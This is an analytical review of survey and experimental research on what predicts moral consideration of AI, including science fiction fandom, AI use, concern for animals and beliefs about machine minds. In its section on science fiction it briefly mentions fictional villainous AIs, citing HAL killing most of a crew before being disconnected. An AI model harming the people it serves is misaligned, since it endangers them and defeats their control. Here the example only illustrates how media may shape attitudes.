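Even a correlation free of acquiescence bias would not show that concern for animals causes concern for AI. Both could come from compassion, or from living among people who discuss ethics. The closest evidence of transfer from animals to AI that Manoli and Pauketat describe is a 2016 study of children aged five and seven, in which those with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than those without one.

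The researchers could not randomly assign dogs to families, and parents who keep dogs may also teach their children to be gentle. A robot dog also looks and moves like the animal these children had learned to treat kindly. Manoli and Pauketat point out that consideration for a dog may not transfer to a language model without a body, and that there is little evidence on whether moral consideration transfers to AI from very different beings.

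An experiment could randomly assign adults to read about the suffering of farm animals or about something neutral, and then measure their concern for AI. It would have to be large. Suppose the reading raised concern for animals by 0.30 standard deviations, and a quarter of that increase carried over to AI. The effect on concern for AI would be

0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 standard deviations,

and researchers would need about 5,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Describing the AI as sentient to half of each group would also test the rival hypothesis, which predicts more transfer when the AI can feel, but this would take more participants still.

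Such an appeal could also backfire. Manoli and Pauketat cite research in which making people feel guilty about neglecting one environmentally friendly behaviour made them less likely to adopt others. Meat-eaters who feel accused of harming chickens may likewise be less willing to give robots moral consideration.

People might also excuse their treatment of AIs in the ways they excuse their treatment of animals. Ioannidou, in *Minding some animals but not others*, found that people judged food animals in ways that suited their own eating habits, even when the animal was the same, as with dairy and beef cows. Someone who relies on an AI at work could have a similar motive to play down its interests. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) raises the possibility that people will accept some AIs as sentient but still give them little moral weight, as many do with animals.

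## Science fiction exposure

Robots in novels and films often have feelings and grievances, so people who know such stories well may find it easier to imagine a real machine that deserves moral consideration. But science fiction also has many computers that kill people, which might make people want to control AI rather than protect it.

Three measures are easy to confuse: how strongly people identify as science fiction fans, how much science fiction they read or watch, and how often they encounter any media about AI. Someone who loved robot stories as a teenager may still feel like a fan after years without reading one. An engineer who reads AI papers every day may have no interest in science fiction.

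Pauketat and Anthis measured sci-fi fan identity by asking respondents to rate four statements, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They drew on social identity theory, which holds that people get self-esteem and a sense of belonging from the groups they identify with. The 2023 AIMS supplement used a single statement, "I am a sci-fi fan".

The main AIMS survey instead asks how often respondents read or watch "robot/AI-related stories, movies, TV shows, comics, news" and other material, including product descriptions and conference papers. Someone who only follows the news can score as high as someone who only watches films. Pauketat and colleagues also average this answer with how often people interact with AI, so their results for "exposure to AI narratives" partly reflect AI use.

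Neither Pauketat and Anthis nor AIMS measured how much science fiction people read or watch. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues used a Science Fiction Hobbyism Scale in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, but to study approval of mind upload, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer.

Approving of mind upload is different from giving AI moral consideration. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), 1,007 people read a story in which tiny robots replace a scientist's brain cells one by one until he wakes up inside a computer, and then judged whether he had acted morally. Someone could approve because the brain was the scientist's own, without any view on what people owe to machines. The paper also cites earlier findings that people who score higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate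 others, approve of mind upload more, so approval is a poor sign of compassion. The earlier studies that link science fiction to approval of mind upload suggest only that people who know the genre are more comfortable with the idea of a mind in a machine.

### Fan identity and moral consideration

Fan identity was one of the four strongest and most consistent predictors of moral consideration of AI in Pauketat and Anthis, along with substratism, techno-animism and positive emotions towards AI. It is a more surprising predictor than the other three, which are beliefs or feelings about technology itself.

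The table shows the results for three outcomes. The last two columns give the expected gap between people who score 7 and people who score 1 on the fan scale, and the variance that fan identity explains beyond the predictors entered before it. Both are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Outcome | β for fan identity | Strongest fans minus non-fans (95% confidence interval) | Variance added |
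|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception, future AI (0 to 100) | .30 | 26 points (15 to 36) | 8% |
| Moral exclusion (1 to 7, higher = less consideration) | −.36 | −2.3 points (−3.0 to −1.6) | 11% |
| Moral expansiveness (0 to 36) | .07 | 1.3 points (−1.0 to 3.7) | Less than 1% |

The first two associations were medium-sized by Cohen's convention and remained significant after FDR correction. By comparison, all the demographic predictors together, including politics and AI use, explained 10% of the variance in future mind perception and 13% in moral exclusion. With that many predictors, we would expect about five percentage points of each by chance.

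Pauketat and Anthis report that their four leading characteristics also predicted other outcomes especially well, including AI rights activism, policy support and the value of future AIs' feelings. Because activism and policy support correlate so closely with moral exclusion, fan identity probably has a coefficient of around .3 for each.

Fans did not have significantly wider moral circles in general. The expansiveness scale mostly covers beings other than AI, so the contrast with the other two outcomes suggests that fans differ in their views of AI rather than in how readily they extend moral concern in general.

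Fans' greater readiness to see minds in future AI could explain part of their support, but probably not all of it. Future mind perception correlates at −.58 with moral exclusion. If we treat the fan coefficients as correlations, the association between mind perception and exclusion among people with equal fan identity is about

(−.58 + .30 × .36) / (1 − .30²) ≈ −.52.

The path from fan identity through mind perception is .30 × −.52 ≈ −.16, a little over two-fifths of the total of −.36. Fans may also be more willing to think that a machine with a mind deserves fair treatment. The two-fifths figure could be too high, because sympathy for AI may lead people to attribute more mind to it.

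Question order could have strengthened these associations. Respondents rated their science fiction fandom before answering the questions about AI, which may have led fans to picture characters from films. The survey's definition of AI also included virtual brain copies, which are common in science fiction.

In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, the report on the AIMS supplement, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) avoided the first problem by asking about science fiction after the questions about AI. In this nationally representative sample, people who identified more strongly as science fiction fans were more supportive of a "bill of rights" to protect sentient AI and more concerned about how people treat AI. They also trusted AI more and felt more positive about it. These are simple correlations, so they could partly reflect other differences between fans and non-fans, such as age.

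The two surveys' agreement is still useful because they recruited different kinds of people. Pauketat and Anthis used Prolific. When Pauketat and colleagues compared Prolific users with a representative sample, the Prolific users expressed less moral concern for AI, even after adjustment for demographics. A lower average does not by itself change a correlation, but frequent online survey-takers could also differ in what being a science fiction fan means to them.

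### Media about AI

In the 2021 wave of AIMS, exposure to AI narratives and information predicted five of the six indices that Pauketat and colleagues classed as moral consideration. One of the six, AS Caution, is a doubtful measure of moral consideration. The other five cover activism, treatment of sentient AI, protection from malicious people, concern for particular kinds of AI, and mind perception, and exposure predicted at least four of them. It also predicted seven of nine forecasts about when AI might become sentient and how people would treat it.

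In contrast, owning an AI device did not predict any of the six indices. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that narratives and information may shape public opinion more than ownership does. The data are not enough to support this, because the exposure index also includes interaction with AI. The counts are also a poor measure of how strong the associations are, since even very weak ones are significant in a sample this large.

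Pauketat and colleagues found that reported exposure rose significantly between 2021 and 2023, while agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell slightly but not significantly. If any kind of exposure increased moral consideration, that agreement should have risen too. The researchers note that media coverage after ChatGPT's release emphasised rapid progress and existential risk. News about dangerous AI may affect people differently from a novel about a lonely robot, but a question that combines the two cannot distinguish their effects.

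The trend is weak evidence against an effect of exposure, however. Suppose exposure rose by 0.2 standard deviations and each standard deviation raised support by 0.2. Support would then have risen by only

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 standard deviations,

which other events of those two years could easily have outweighed.

In the 2023 supplement, science fiction exposure significantly predicted at least five of eight indices. Only three of the eight concern AI minds or the treatment of AI, so exposure may not have predicted any of them.

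The supplement also included the item "Reality matches science fiction". People who agreed perceived slightly more existential risk from AI, but agreement also correlated moderately with trust in AI and positive feelings about it. This is odd because people who perceived more risk generally trusted AI less. Some respondents may think of AI as momentous in both good and bad ways, and a habit of agreeing with statements could also have contributed. The item does not specify which science fiction, so a person thinking of friendly androids and one thinking of killer robots could give the same answer.

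### Why fans might be more supportive

Pauketat and Anthis mention several ways that stories could change people's attitudes, including persuasion by the narrative, identifying with a character, taking a character's perspective, and practising social skills with fictional AIs. A reader who follows a robot's hopes and fears through a novel practises treating a machine as someone with interests.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that many fictional AIs are villains. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis speculated that such stories might contribute to people's fear of AI, yet science fiction fans in their survey were more trusting and positive than other people. Perhaps fans remember the sympathetic robots better, but even a villain can make a machine mind seem plausible. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills most of the crew, then tells the astronaut disconnecting it that it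 is afraid. Viewers may conclude that AI is dangerous and also that it could suffer.

Alternatively, people already open to the idea of machine minds may choose these stories. Someone who is sure that a robot could never feel anything may find a film about a heartbroken robot silly and watch something else.

Openness to new experiences, youth or interest in technology could also lead people to enjoy science fiction and sympathise with AI, without the stories affecting their views.

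Social identity theory suggests that belonging to a group of science fiction fans may itself affect support for AI moral consideration. If fans talk to other fans who take robot rights seriously, they may adopt that view as part of being a fan, regardless of how much science fiction they read.

| Explanation | If researchers assign people a sympathetic robot story | If researchers follow people over time | If researchers adjust for openness, age and interest in technology |
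|---|---|---|---|
| Stories change attitudes | Support rises | Reading more comes before a rise in support | The association remains |
| Supportive people choose such stories | No change | Support comes before reading more | The association remains |
| Another characteristic causes both | No change | Neither leads to the other | The association disappears |
| Fans adopt their group's views | Little change without contact with fans | Becoming a fan comes before a rise in support | The association remains, even among people who read equally often |

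More than one of these explanations could be true. A child who is curious about robots might choose a story about them, become more sympathetic to machines by reading it, and then look for more robot stories.

The existing data count most against the idea that another characteristic causes both science fiction fan identity and moral consideration of AIs. Pauketat and Anthis adjusted the fan coefficients for age, so youth is unlikely to explain them. They did not adjust them for openness, which they entered in a later block, but the coefficient for openness provides a test. Openness alone could produce the association of −.36 between fan identity and moral exclusion only if its correlations with the two multiplied to −.36, for example .6 with fan identity and −.6 with moral exclusion.

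Pauketat and Anthis measured openness with only two items, which correlated at .39. This implies a reliability of about .56 and would reduce each correlation from .6 to about .45. Even so, with fan identity held fixed, openness should still have had a coefficient for moral exclusion of about

(−.45 + .36 × .45) / (1 − .45²) ≈ −.36.

The actual coefficient was .04, and it was .01 for future mind perception, where openness should also have mattered. These coefficients are also adjusted for techno-animism and other beliefs, which could hide some of the influence of openness, but they are not evidence of the strong common cause that this explanation requires.

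The same reasoning applies to affinity for technology, whose coefficients for both outcomes were close to zero. But that scale measures how well people get on with technology. Someone can be fascinated by AI without being good with technology, and that fascination could still lead them both to science fiction and to moral concern for AI.

It is harder to tell whether stories change attitudes or whether people who already support AI moral consideration choose those stories. Fan identity predicts support even after adjusting for an index that includes exposure to AI-related media. Identity could matter more than the amount people read, but the media question covered only the past year, and fan identity may reflect decades of reading.

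Early exposure may be especially important. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues reported that older people condemned mind upload more than younger people did, according to a passage from their paper quoted in the LessWrong post *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*. They see this, together with the results for the hobbyism scale, as a sign that meeting such ideas in books and films from a young age matters. The age difference could have other causes, such as older people's greater religiosity. Researchers could test the idea by asking adults what they read and watched as children, although fans of science fiction may remember more of it.

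Pauketat and Anthis ask whether fan identity would still matter if a survey presented AI as something ordinary, such as the next version of a home assistance device. The association should be weaker for such a device if fans are supportive because the word "robot" reminds them of beloved characters, but it should change less if they are supportive because they believe that any machine could in principle have a mind. Pauketat and Anthis also wonder whether fandom will matter less as real AI becomes more sophisticated. The 2023 supplement still found an association several months after ChatGPT's release, but its questions differed too much from those of 2021 to show whether the association had weakened.

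### Testing the effect of stories

Neither AIMS nor Pauketat and Anthis assigned people to read or watch anything. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues used a science fiction story, but every participant read the same one, so their study could not measure its effect.

In the experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, describing an AI as sentient raised moral consideration for it. The paper also cites earlier research in which people showed more concern for AIs after researchers emphasised the AIs' human-likeness, helpfulness to others, autonomy or capacity for experience. Sympathetic robot characters usually have all four qualities, so stories about them could plausibly raise moral consideration too, at least briefly.

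However, people may care about a robot in a story without becoming more concerned about real AI. They know the author gave the robot feelings, and they can still see a chatbot as a mere program.

To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign people to read a story about a sympathetic AI, one about a villainous AI, or one without any AI. They would then ask about real or possible AIs that did not appear in the stories, both immediately and a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, they would need about 390 people per group. If the difference halved within a month, they would need about 1,570 per group at the follow-up, and would have to recruit more at the start to allow for dropouts.

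A fourth group could read a factual article with the same information about AI as the sympathetic story. If the article increased support as much as the story did, the information would matter more than the storytelling. Years of reading might have an effect even if a single story did not, so researchers would also need to follow the same people for much longer, ideally from childhood.

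## Frequency of AI use

"AI use" has changed in meaning more since 2021 than any other characteristic in these surveys. In 2021, using AI at home often meant owning a robot vacuum or giving commands to a voice assistant. By 2024, it could mean chatting every day with a language model that writes fluently about almost anything, including feelings. Owning a robot vacuum gives people little reason to think about machine minds, so findings from 2021 may not apply to people who use chatbots.

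Frequent use of AI could plausibly raise or lower people's moral consideration for it. Psychologists have long found that contact between human groups tends to reduce prejudice, and contact with AI might work the same way. But someone who uses a chatbot to reformat spreadsheets may come to see it as a tool, and its mistakes may convince them that it understands nothing.

| Survey | What the question covered | Answers |
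|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and Anthis, 2021 | Interaction with AI or robotic devices, averaged with exposure to media about AI | 0 (never) to 5 (daily) |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 | Owning "AI or robotic devices that can detect their environment and respond appropriately" | Yes or no |
| Pauketat and colleagues, AIMS 2021 | Interaction with devices "that respond to you and that can choose their own behavior", averaged with media exposure | Frequency |
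| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Use of generative AI such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DALL-E and Midjourney | 0 (never) to 6 (more than once a day) |

Even within one survey, people can interpret these questions differently. Someone whose robot vacuum runs every morning might answer "daily", or "only on rare occasions" if they don't count its cleaning as interaction. The 2024 question is clearer, but it covers both image generators and chatbots, and making pictures is a very different experience from having a conversation.

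### Robots and smart devices

One of the earliest results concerns robots rather than chatbots. In *Attitudes, Prior Interaction, and Petitioner Credibility Predict Support for Considering the Rights of Robots* (2018), Spence, Edwards and Edwards showed 167 undergraduates a video in which either a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition for robot rights. Anthis and colleagues report that 46% said they would sign, whether the human or the robot asked. Students were more likely to say they would sign if they had prior experience of robots, had positive attitudes to robots, or found the petitioner credible.

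Agreeing to a petition in a study requires no sacrifice. Students who have already met a robot may also be unusual, since some probably sought out robots because they liked them. The experiment randomly assigned the petitioner but not prior experience, so it can't show whether meeting robots made students more supportive.

In Pauketat and Anthis's 2021 survey, people who interacted with AI more often perceived more mind in future AI (β = .19) and morally excluded AI less (β = −.19). Both associations remained significant after FDR correction. People who scored 5 on the interaction index were expected to score 14 points higher on mind perception (out of 100; 95% CI 5 to 23) and 1.0 point lower on the seven-point exclusion scale (95% CI 0.4 to 1.7) than people who scored 1.

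These associations are small by Cohen's convention, but no other variable in the demographic block had a larger coefficient for either outcome. Frequency of interaction alone accounted for about 3% of the variance in each outcome. Interaction frequency did not significantly predict moral expansiveness (β = .07), so people with more AI contact don't seem to be more caring in general.

However, the index is only partly a measure of use. Answers about interaction and media exposure correlated at .40, and either could be responsible for the results. Suppose that the two answers had similar spreads and that only interaction mattered, so that media exposure was related to the outcome only because it tends to accompany interaction. If interaction correlated at ρ with the outcome, the index would correlate at

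ρ (1 + .40) / √(2 (1 + .40)) ≈ .84ρ.

Treating the coefficient of .19 as a correlation gives a ρ of about .23 for interaction. If only media exposure mattered, its correlation with the outcome would be .23, and that of interaction would be only .40 × .23 ≈ .09. The published coefficient is compatible with either figure for interaction, or anything between them.

The sample also had little contact with AI by later standards. On average, respondents interacted with AI or encountered media about it a few times a year. About 39% owned a robot or AI device, but only 4%, or about 11 people, worked with one. The study therefore can't show much about people who use AI all day.

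Owning a device seems to matter little in itself. In Pauketat and colleagues' 2021 data, ownership predicted neither moral consideration nor forecasts about sentient AI. If about two-fifths of respondents owned a device, as in Pauketat and Anthis's sample, a gap of roughly 0.13 standard deviations between owners and non-owners would have been statistically significant, so a true gap of more than about 0.25 is unlikely.

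This null result does not contradict Pauketat and Anthis's finding about interaction. Owning a device is different from interacting with it, and the AIMS regressions also included the index that combines interaction with media exposure. The ownership coefficient measures only what owning a device adds for people with the same score on that index. Pauketat and colleagues' examples of devices are robotic vacuums and home management systems, so the result provides little evidence about talking to a chatbot.

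Anthis and colleagues found many significant differences in opinion by frequency of AI interaction across the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, even after correcting for family-wise error. ChatGPT was released between the two years' surveys, so people who reported the same frequency in 2021 and 2023 may have had quite different experiences with AI. A single coefficient for the combined data would average over both periods.

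### Generative AI

The most detailed evidence about chatbots and image generators comes from Dreksler and colleagues' 2024 survey. The public averaged 2.8 on its use scale, just below "about once a month", while AI researchers averaged 4.4, between weekly and daily.

The table shows how the public's answers varied with use. Averages are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

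| Statement | Public average | More frequent users agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake | 0.10 | More |
| Society should protect the welfare of AI without subjective experience for its own sake | −0.58 | More |
| Society should protect the welfare of businesses for their own sake | 0.24 | More |
| AI with subjective experience should have legal protection from harm | 0.31 | More |
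| It should be respected and treated the same as other people | 0.23 | More |
| It should be cared for and protected, as people treat their pets | 0.40 | More |
| It should be held accountable for its actions | 1.22 | Less |
| Developers should actively try to build it | −0.35 | More |
| Governments should ban it | −0.13 | Less |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 0.76 | Less |
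| It would behave more morally towards humanity than other AI | 0.16 | More |

Like the survey's other regression results, these are exploratory. But the results on legal protection, respect, care and welfare all point in the same direction, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

The results for AI with subjective experience seem to reflect moral concern. Frequent users were more in favour of protecting the AI's welfare, which the question specified was for the AI's own sake, and of treating it with respect and care. On their own, these results would suggest that people who use AI more are more inclined to see it as a moral patient.

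The answers about AI without subjective experience make this explanation less convincing. Such an AI feels nothing by definition, so concern about suffering can't explain why frequent users were more supportive of protecting it, or at least less opposed. The same association appeared among AI researchers, who presumably understood that such an AI can't suffer. Some respondents may have thought an AI could have interests without experiences. Others may have wanted to protect a useful technology, even though the question asked about protecting the AI for its own sake.

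Frequent users among the public were also more supportive of protecting businesses. A favourable attitude to technology and the companies that make it could explain their support for both AI and businesses, whereas sympathy for AI as a possible victim would not explain their support for businesses.

Most of the other results fit this interpretation. Frequent users wanted developers to build AI with subjective experience, opposed bans and thought such AI less dangerous. Someone mainly worried that AI might suffer could reasonably prefer that nobody create AI capable of suffering. But these results are also compatible with real concern, because someone who expects such AI to have a good life might welcome its creation and want the law to protect it.

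Frequent users agreed less with statements about accountability, bans and danger, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain the pattern. They may have agreed less with the accountability statements because experience with chatbots led them to think that an AI's user or developer is responsible for what it does. They may also be lenient towards a technology they like.

### Seeing minds in chatbots

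Using AI could lead people to give it more moral consideration if it makes them more likely to believe that it has a mind. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 US residents and found that most attributed some possibility of subjective experience to ChatGPT. More frequent users of such systems attributed more of it. Pauketat and Anthis's result for future mind perception is similar, although it concerns AI and robots in general and predates ChatGPT.

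In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, frequency of AI use did not predict the public's forecasts of when AI with subjective experience would exist. Colombatto and Fleming's study asked whether a particular chatbot, ChatGPT, has subjective experience, so the survey is not a replication of it. Someone can think ChatGPT is slightly more likely to be conscious than other people do and still give the same date for when an AI will more likely than not be conscious.

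AI researchers who used generative AI more often did expect AI with subjective experience sooner. The median forecast was 2088 among the 27 researchers who had tried generative AI once or twice and stopped, and 2043 among the 151 who used it more than once a day. Most of the difference seems to be between researchers who hardly used generative AI and everyone else, since the medians for monthly, weekly and daily users were 2050, 2050 and 2048. The medians are more informative than the regression coefficient, which is distorted by extreme forecasts.

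Using AI may not cause this difference. Researchers who think the technology is advancing quickly have reason to use it more and to expect every milestone sooner, including subjective experience. Only 48 of the 428 researchers in this analysis used generative AI less than once a month, so the medians for infrequent users are imprecise.

AI use was also related to whom people would trust to determine whether an AI system has subjective experience. Researchers who used generative AI more gave more weight to the system's own reports, while frequent users among the public instead gave more weight to moral philosophers and philosophers of mind. This could matter if a chatbot claims to have feelings, because frequent users would hear such claims more often and, at least among researchers, would take them more seriously.

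Being polite to a chatbot is poor evidence that someone believes it has a mind. Anthis and colleagues review research showing that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without consciously believing that computers have human characteristics. People also develop routines with voice assistants through repeated use, so someone who has thanked one every day for years may be no more concerned about its welfare than when they started.

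### Contact, choice and approval

People who use AI more might give it more moral consideration for at least three reasons. Contact with AI may increase concern for it, people who are already sympathetic to it may choose to use it more, or a favourable attitude to technology may lead to both use and support.

In AIMS, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, while AI use spread. If contact with AI strongly increased concern, agreement should have risen. If average use rose by one standard deviation over this period, and this raised support by 0.19 standard deviations, as Pauketat and Anthis's coefficients imply, agreement would have risen to about 81%, assuming attitudes follow a bell curve. Other influences would then have had to lower support by about half a standard deviation to bring agreement down to 64%. This is possible, since people also read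 a great deal about the dangers of AI in those years, but the trend does not support the idea that contact increases concern.

Comparing AI researchers with the public is another rough test. Researchers' average use was about 0.95 standard deviations higher. If each standard deviation of use raised support by 0.10, researchers would be more supportive by about

0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations.

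In Dreksler and colleagues' data, researchers were on average more supportive than the public of protecting the welfare of AI with subjective experience, but only by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11. This is compatible with both the predicted gap and no gap. For AI without subjective experience, researchers were less supportive than the public by about 0.4 standard deviations, even though more frequent users were more supportive within each group. Technical knowledge, or some other difference between researchers and the public, evidently matters much more for this question than frequency of use.

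The evidence that sympathetic people choose to use AI is indirect. Pauketat and Anthis cite a 2020 study in which people with more positive emotions towards robots were more willing to interact with them. Choice probably mattered most in 2021, when few people needed AI for their work and enthusiasts could buy devices for fun. As employers adopt AI, more people use it whether they like it or not. The association between use and support should then weaken if it exists because sympathetic people choose to use AI, but persist if using AI increases support. Researchers could test this directly by asking survey respondents whether their use is voluntary.

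Moral concern for AI could also lead people to use it less. Many people who care about farm animals avoid eating them, and someone who suspects that chatbots can suffer might avoid giving them tedious work. Such people are probably rare so far, but if they became more common, heavy users could have less moral concern for AI, on average, than people who abstain.

A general approval of AI would not need to be strongly related to use or support to produce the observed associations. If approval correlated at .4 with frequency of use and at .4 with support for AI moral consideration, it would create a correlation of

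.4 × .4 = .16

between use and support, even if neither affected the other. This is close to the .19 that Pauketat and Anthis found. Their coefficients for interaction are not adjusted for affinity for technology or positive emotions towards AI. Dreksler and colleagues' regressions did not include a measure of general attitudes to technology either.

Pauketat and Anthis's data are public, so researchers could check how far the coefficient for interaction falls when they control for positive emotions. A large fall would be consistent with approval explaining the association. But it would not rule out an effect of contact, because using AI could make people like it, and liking it could make them care about it. Researchers would need to know whether use or liking changed first to distinguish these possibilities.

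None of these surveys followed the same people as their use changed, and none assigned people to use AI. Researchers could do the latter by giving a random half of participants free access to a chatbot and reminders to use it. Some would ignore it, and some in the other half would use AI anyway. Suppose 70% of the first group and 30% of the second became daily users, and the first group ended up 0.08 standard deviations more supportive. If the offer affected support only by creating daily users, the effect of daily use on the people it persuaded would be

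0.08 / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20 standard deviations.

An 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.08 would require about 2,450 people in each group. Employers who introduce AI in some offices before others could provide a cheaper test, as long as they don't start with the offices whose staff are keenest to use it.

### How often and what for

How often people use AI doesn't show what they use it for. A programmer who sends a chatbot forty requests a day and a lonely person who talks to an AI companion every evening would both count as frequent users, but the programmer might see the AI as a faster search engine, while the other person might see it as a friend.

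Research suggests that people's attitudes toward an AI depend on what kind of AI it is. Pauketat and Anthis describe a 2018 experiment by Wang and Krumhuber in which people attributed more emotional capacity to robots built for companionship than to robots built for profit. People were also more willing to protect social robots from electric shocks when the robots were highly valuable. In AIMS 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that people tended to have more moral concern for the kinds of AI they saw as more closely connected to humans.

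These studies compare types of AI, not types of user, so they do not show that people become more concerned about AI when they start using a companion chatbot, let alone that their concern extends to other systems. For example, someone might care deeply about their companion but not about the same model in a bank's customer service chatbot.

If social use raises concern and practical use has no effect or lowers it, the association with total frequency depends on the mixture of uses in the sample. For example, suppose daily social users score 0.5 standard deviations higher on moral consideration than people who don't use AI, and daily practical users score 0.1 lower. If one daily user in three is mainly a social user, daily users as a whole would score higher by

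(1/3 × 0.5) − (2/3 × 0.1) = 0.10 standard deviations.

If only one in six is mainly a social user, the gap falls to zero. Two surveys could therefore find different associations between frequency of use and moral consideration even if each kind of use had the same association in both.

The frequency scales also fail to distinguish among heavy users. In Dreksler and colleagues' analysis of researchers' forecasts, 35% were in the top category, which includes both people who use generative AI twice a day and people who use it for hours. It would be more informative to ask how long people use AI, what they use it for and whether they talk to it about personal matters. Companion users would still differ from other people in relevant ways, because someone who readily sees a machine as a friend is more likely to download a companion.

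## Beliefs about AI minds compared with demographics

Age, gender, religion, politics, diet and AI use mostly have coefficients below .2 for moral consideration of AI. Beliefs about AI itself predict moral consideration better, as one would expect, since two people can match on all six of those characteristics and still disagree about whether a machine could suffer or whether its suffering would matter. However, some of the questions used to measure these beliefs are close to direct questions about moral consideration.

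### Variance explained by each block

The table shows how much variance Pauketat and Anthis's models explained in total after each of the six blocks of predictors was added. The figures in brackets are adjusted for the number of predictors.

| Predictors in the model | Future mind perception | Moral expansiveness | Moral exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics, with diet, religion, politics and AI interaction | 10% (5%) | 3% (0%) | 13% (8%) |
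| Plus future orientation and abstract thinking | 10% (4%) | 7% (1%) | 13% (7%) |
| Plus social dominance orientation and sci-fi fan identity | 18% (12%) | 7% (1%) | 24% (19%) |
| Plus broad outlooks, such as techno-animism | 30% (23%) | 12% (5%) | 45% (40%) |
| Plus attitudes to technology, such as substratism | 42% (35%) | 16% (7%) | 64% (61%) |
| Plus emotions towards AI | 44% (37%) | 17% (7%) | 70% (66%) |

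Demographics had an advantage in this comparison because they entered the model first, but the later blocks still added 57 percentage points for moral exclusion. However, the sample included few older or conservative people. A more varied sample would probably raise the 13% for demographics, but only a large increase would change the conclusion.

Beliefs about AI matter much less for moral expansiveness, which mostly concerns beings other than AI. Besides global citizenship, the clearest predictor of moral expansiveness was a habit of abstract thinking (β = .19), which Pauketat and Anthis measured by asking, for example, whether "getting nutrition" or "chewing and swallowing" better describes eating. The full set of predictors did best on outcomes about how people should treat AI. It explained 66% of the variance in activism, 63% in policy support and 59% in the value people place on future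 AI's feelings, but only 28% in perceptions of mind in current AI and 19% in donations.

### Substratism, techno-animism and emotions

The blocks mix beliefs about AI with other things. The fourth, for instance, contains openness to experience as well as techno-animism. The published statistics make it possible to estimate what each predictor adds by itself. If a predictor has a t-statistic of t in a model with n people and k predictors, the share of variance it adds is

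t² (1 − R²) / (n − k − 1).

For substratism and moral exclusion, this is

10.10² × (1 − .64) / 253 ≈ .145.

Substratism therefore adds more predictive power than the fourteen demographic variables did together, even after controlling for those variables and thirteen others. The table compares substratism with other beliefs and feelings.

| Predictor | What respondents rated | β, future mind perception | β, moral exclusion | Variance added, moral exclusion |
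|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | Statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" | −.30 | .48 | 14–15% |
| Techno-animism | Statements about spirits in technology and the boundary between technology and humanity | .28 | −.38 | 9% |
| Positive emotions | Their respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement towards AI | .19 | −.29 | 5% |
| Human-AI overlap | How connected humans and AI are, by choosing among seven pairs of circles | .18 | −.15 | 2% |
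| Human-centric norms | Whether people important to them eat meat, think AI cannot have feelings, and so on | −.03 | .15 | 2% |
| Anthropomorphism | Human-like capacities of robots, animals and other nonhumans | .08 | −.07 | Less than 1% |
| Realistic threat | Threats such as job losses | −.10 | .06 | Less than 1% |
| Negative emotions | Their disgust, contempt, anger, horror, fear and anxiety towards AI | −.01 | −.05 | Less than 1% |

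The first five associations with moral exclusion remained significant after FDR correction. The association with substratism is also large. People who scored 7 on the substratism scale would score about 3.4 points higher on the seven-point exclusion scale than people who scored 1 (95% CI 2.7 to 4.0). The corresponding gap between the political extremes was about one point.

Negative emotions predicted almost nothing once positive emotions were in the model, which suggests that people can fear AI and still think that standards of fairness apply to it. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that encouraging positive emotions could increase moral consideration. That would work only if emotions such as admiration lead people to want fair treatment for robots. People who already want fair treatment for robots may also come to feel compassion for them as a result.

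### Beliefs in the national samples

In the 2021 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues also entered demographics first and psychological characteristics afterwards. Techno-animism was a stronger and more consistent predictor of moral consideration than anthropomorphism, in line with the Prolific study. Respondents who thought that people important to them deny feelings to AI expressed more moral concern for it, the opposite of what Pauketat and Anthis found for perceived social norms. AIMS measured these norms with a single question, so this result may not mean much.

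*World-Making* reports the most detailed regression results for a national sample, although the outcomes are forecasts about a future with sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues included mind perception, techno-animism and anthropomorphism as predictors, but not substratism. The table gives their coefficients for each forecast. The fourth column uses the published correlations to estimate how much variance these three beliefs would explain in a model with no other predictors.

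| Forecast | Mind perception (β) | Techno-animism (β) | Anthropomorphism (β) | Variance explained by these three alone | Variance explained by all 26 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exploit AI for its labour | .15 | .09 | .13 | 10% | 12% |
| People treat AI cruelly | .14 | .19 | .18 | 20% | 22% |
| Scientists use AI as research subjects | .21 | .03 | .12 | 13% | 15% |
| AI welfare is an important social issue | .20 | .20 | .21 | 32% | 35% |
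| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | .18 | .26 | .21 | 37% | 40% |
| It is important to reduce the share of unhappy AI | .20 | .15 | .21 | 25% | 27% |

The advocacy forecast shows how the calculation works. It correlated at .51 with mind perception and .55 with each of the other two beliefs. Taking into account how closely the beliefs correlate with one another, a model with only these three would give them coefficients of about .21, .28 and .20. The variance explained is the sum of each correlation multiplied by its coefficient:

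.51 × .21 + .55 × .28 + .55 × .20 ≈ .37.

The other 23 predictors include age, gender, education, income, religion, politics, diet, exposure to AI and perceived threat. Together they add only two or three percentage points to the variation explained for any forecast. This calculation attributes any overlap in what beliefs and demographics explain to beliefs, whereas Pauketat and Anthis's order attributes it to demographics. Beliefs explain more of the differences between people than demographics do in either order.

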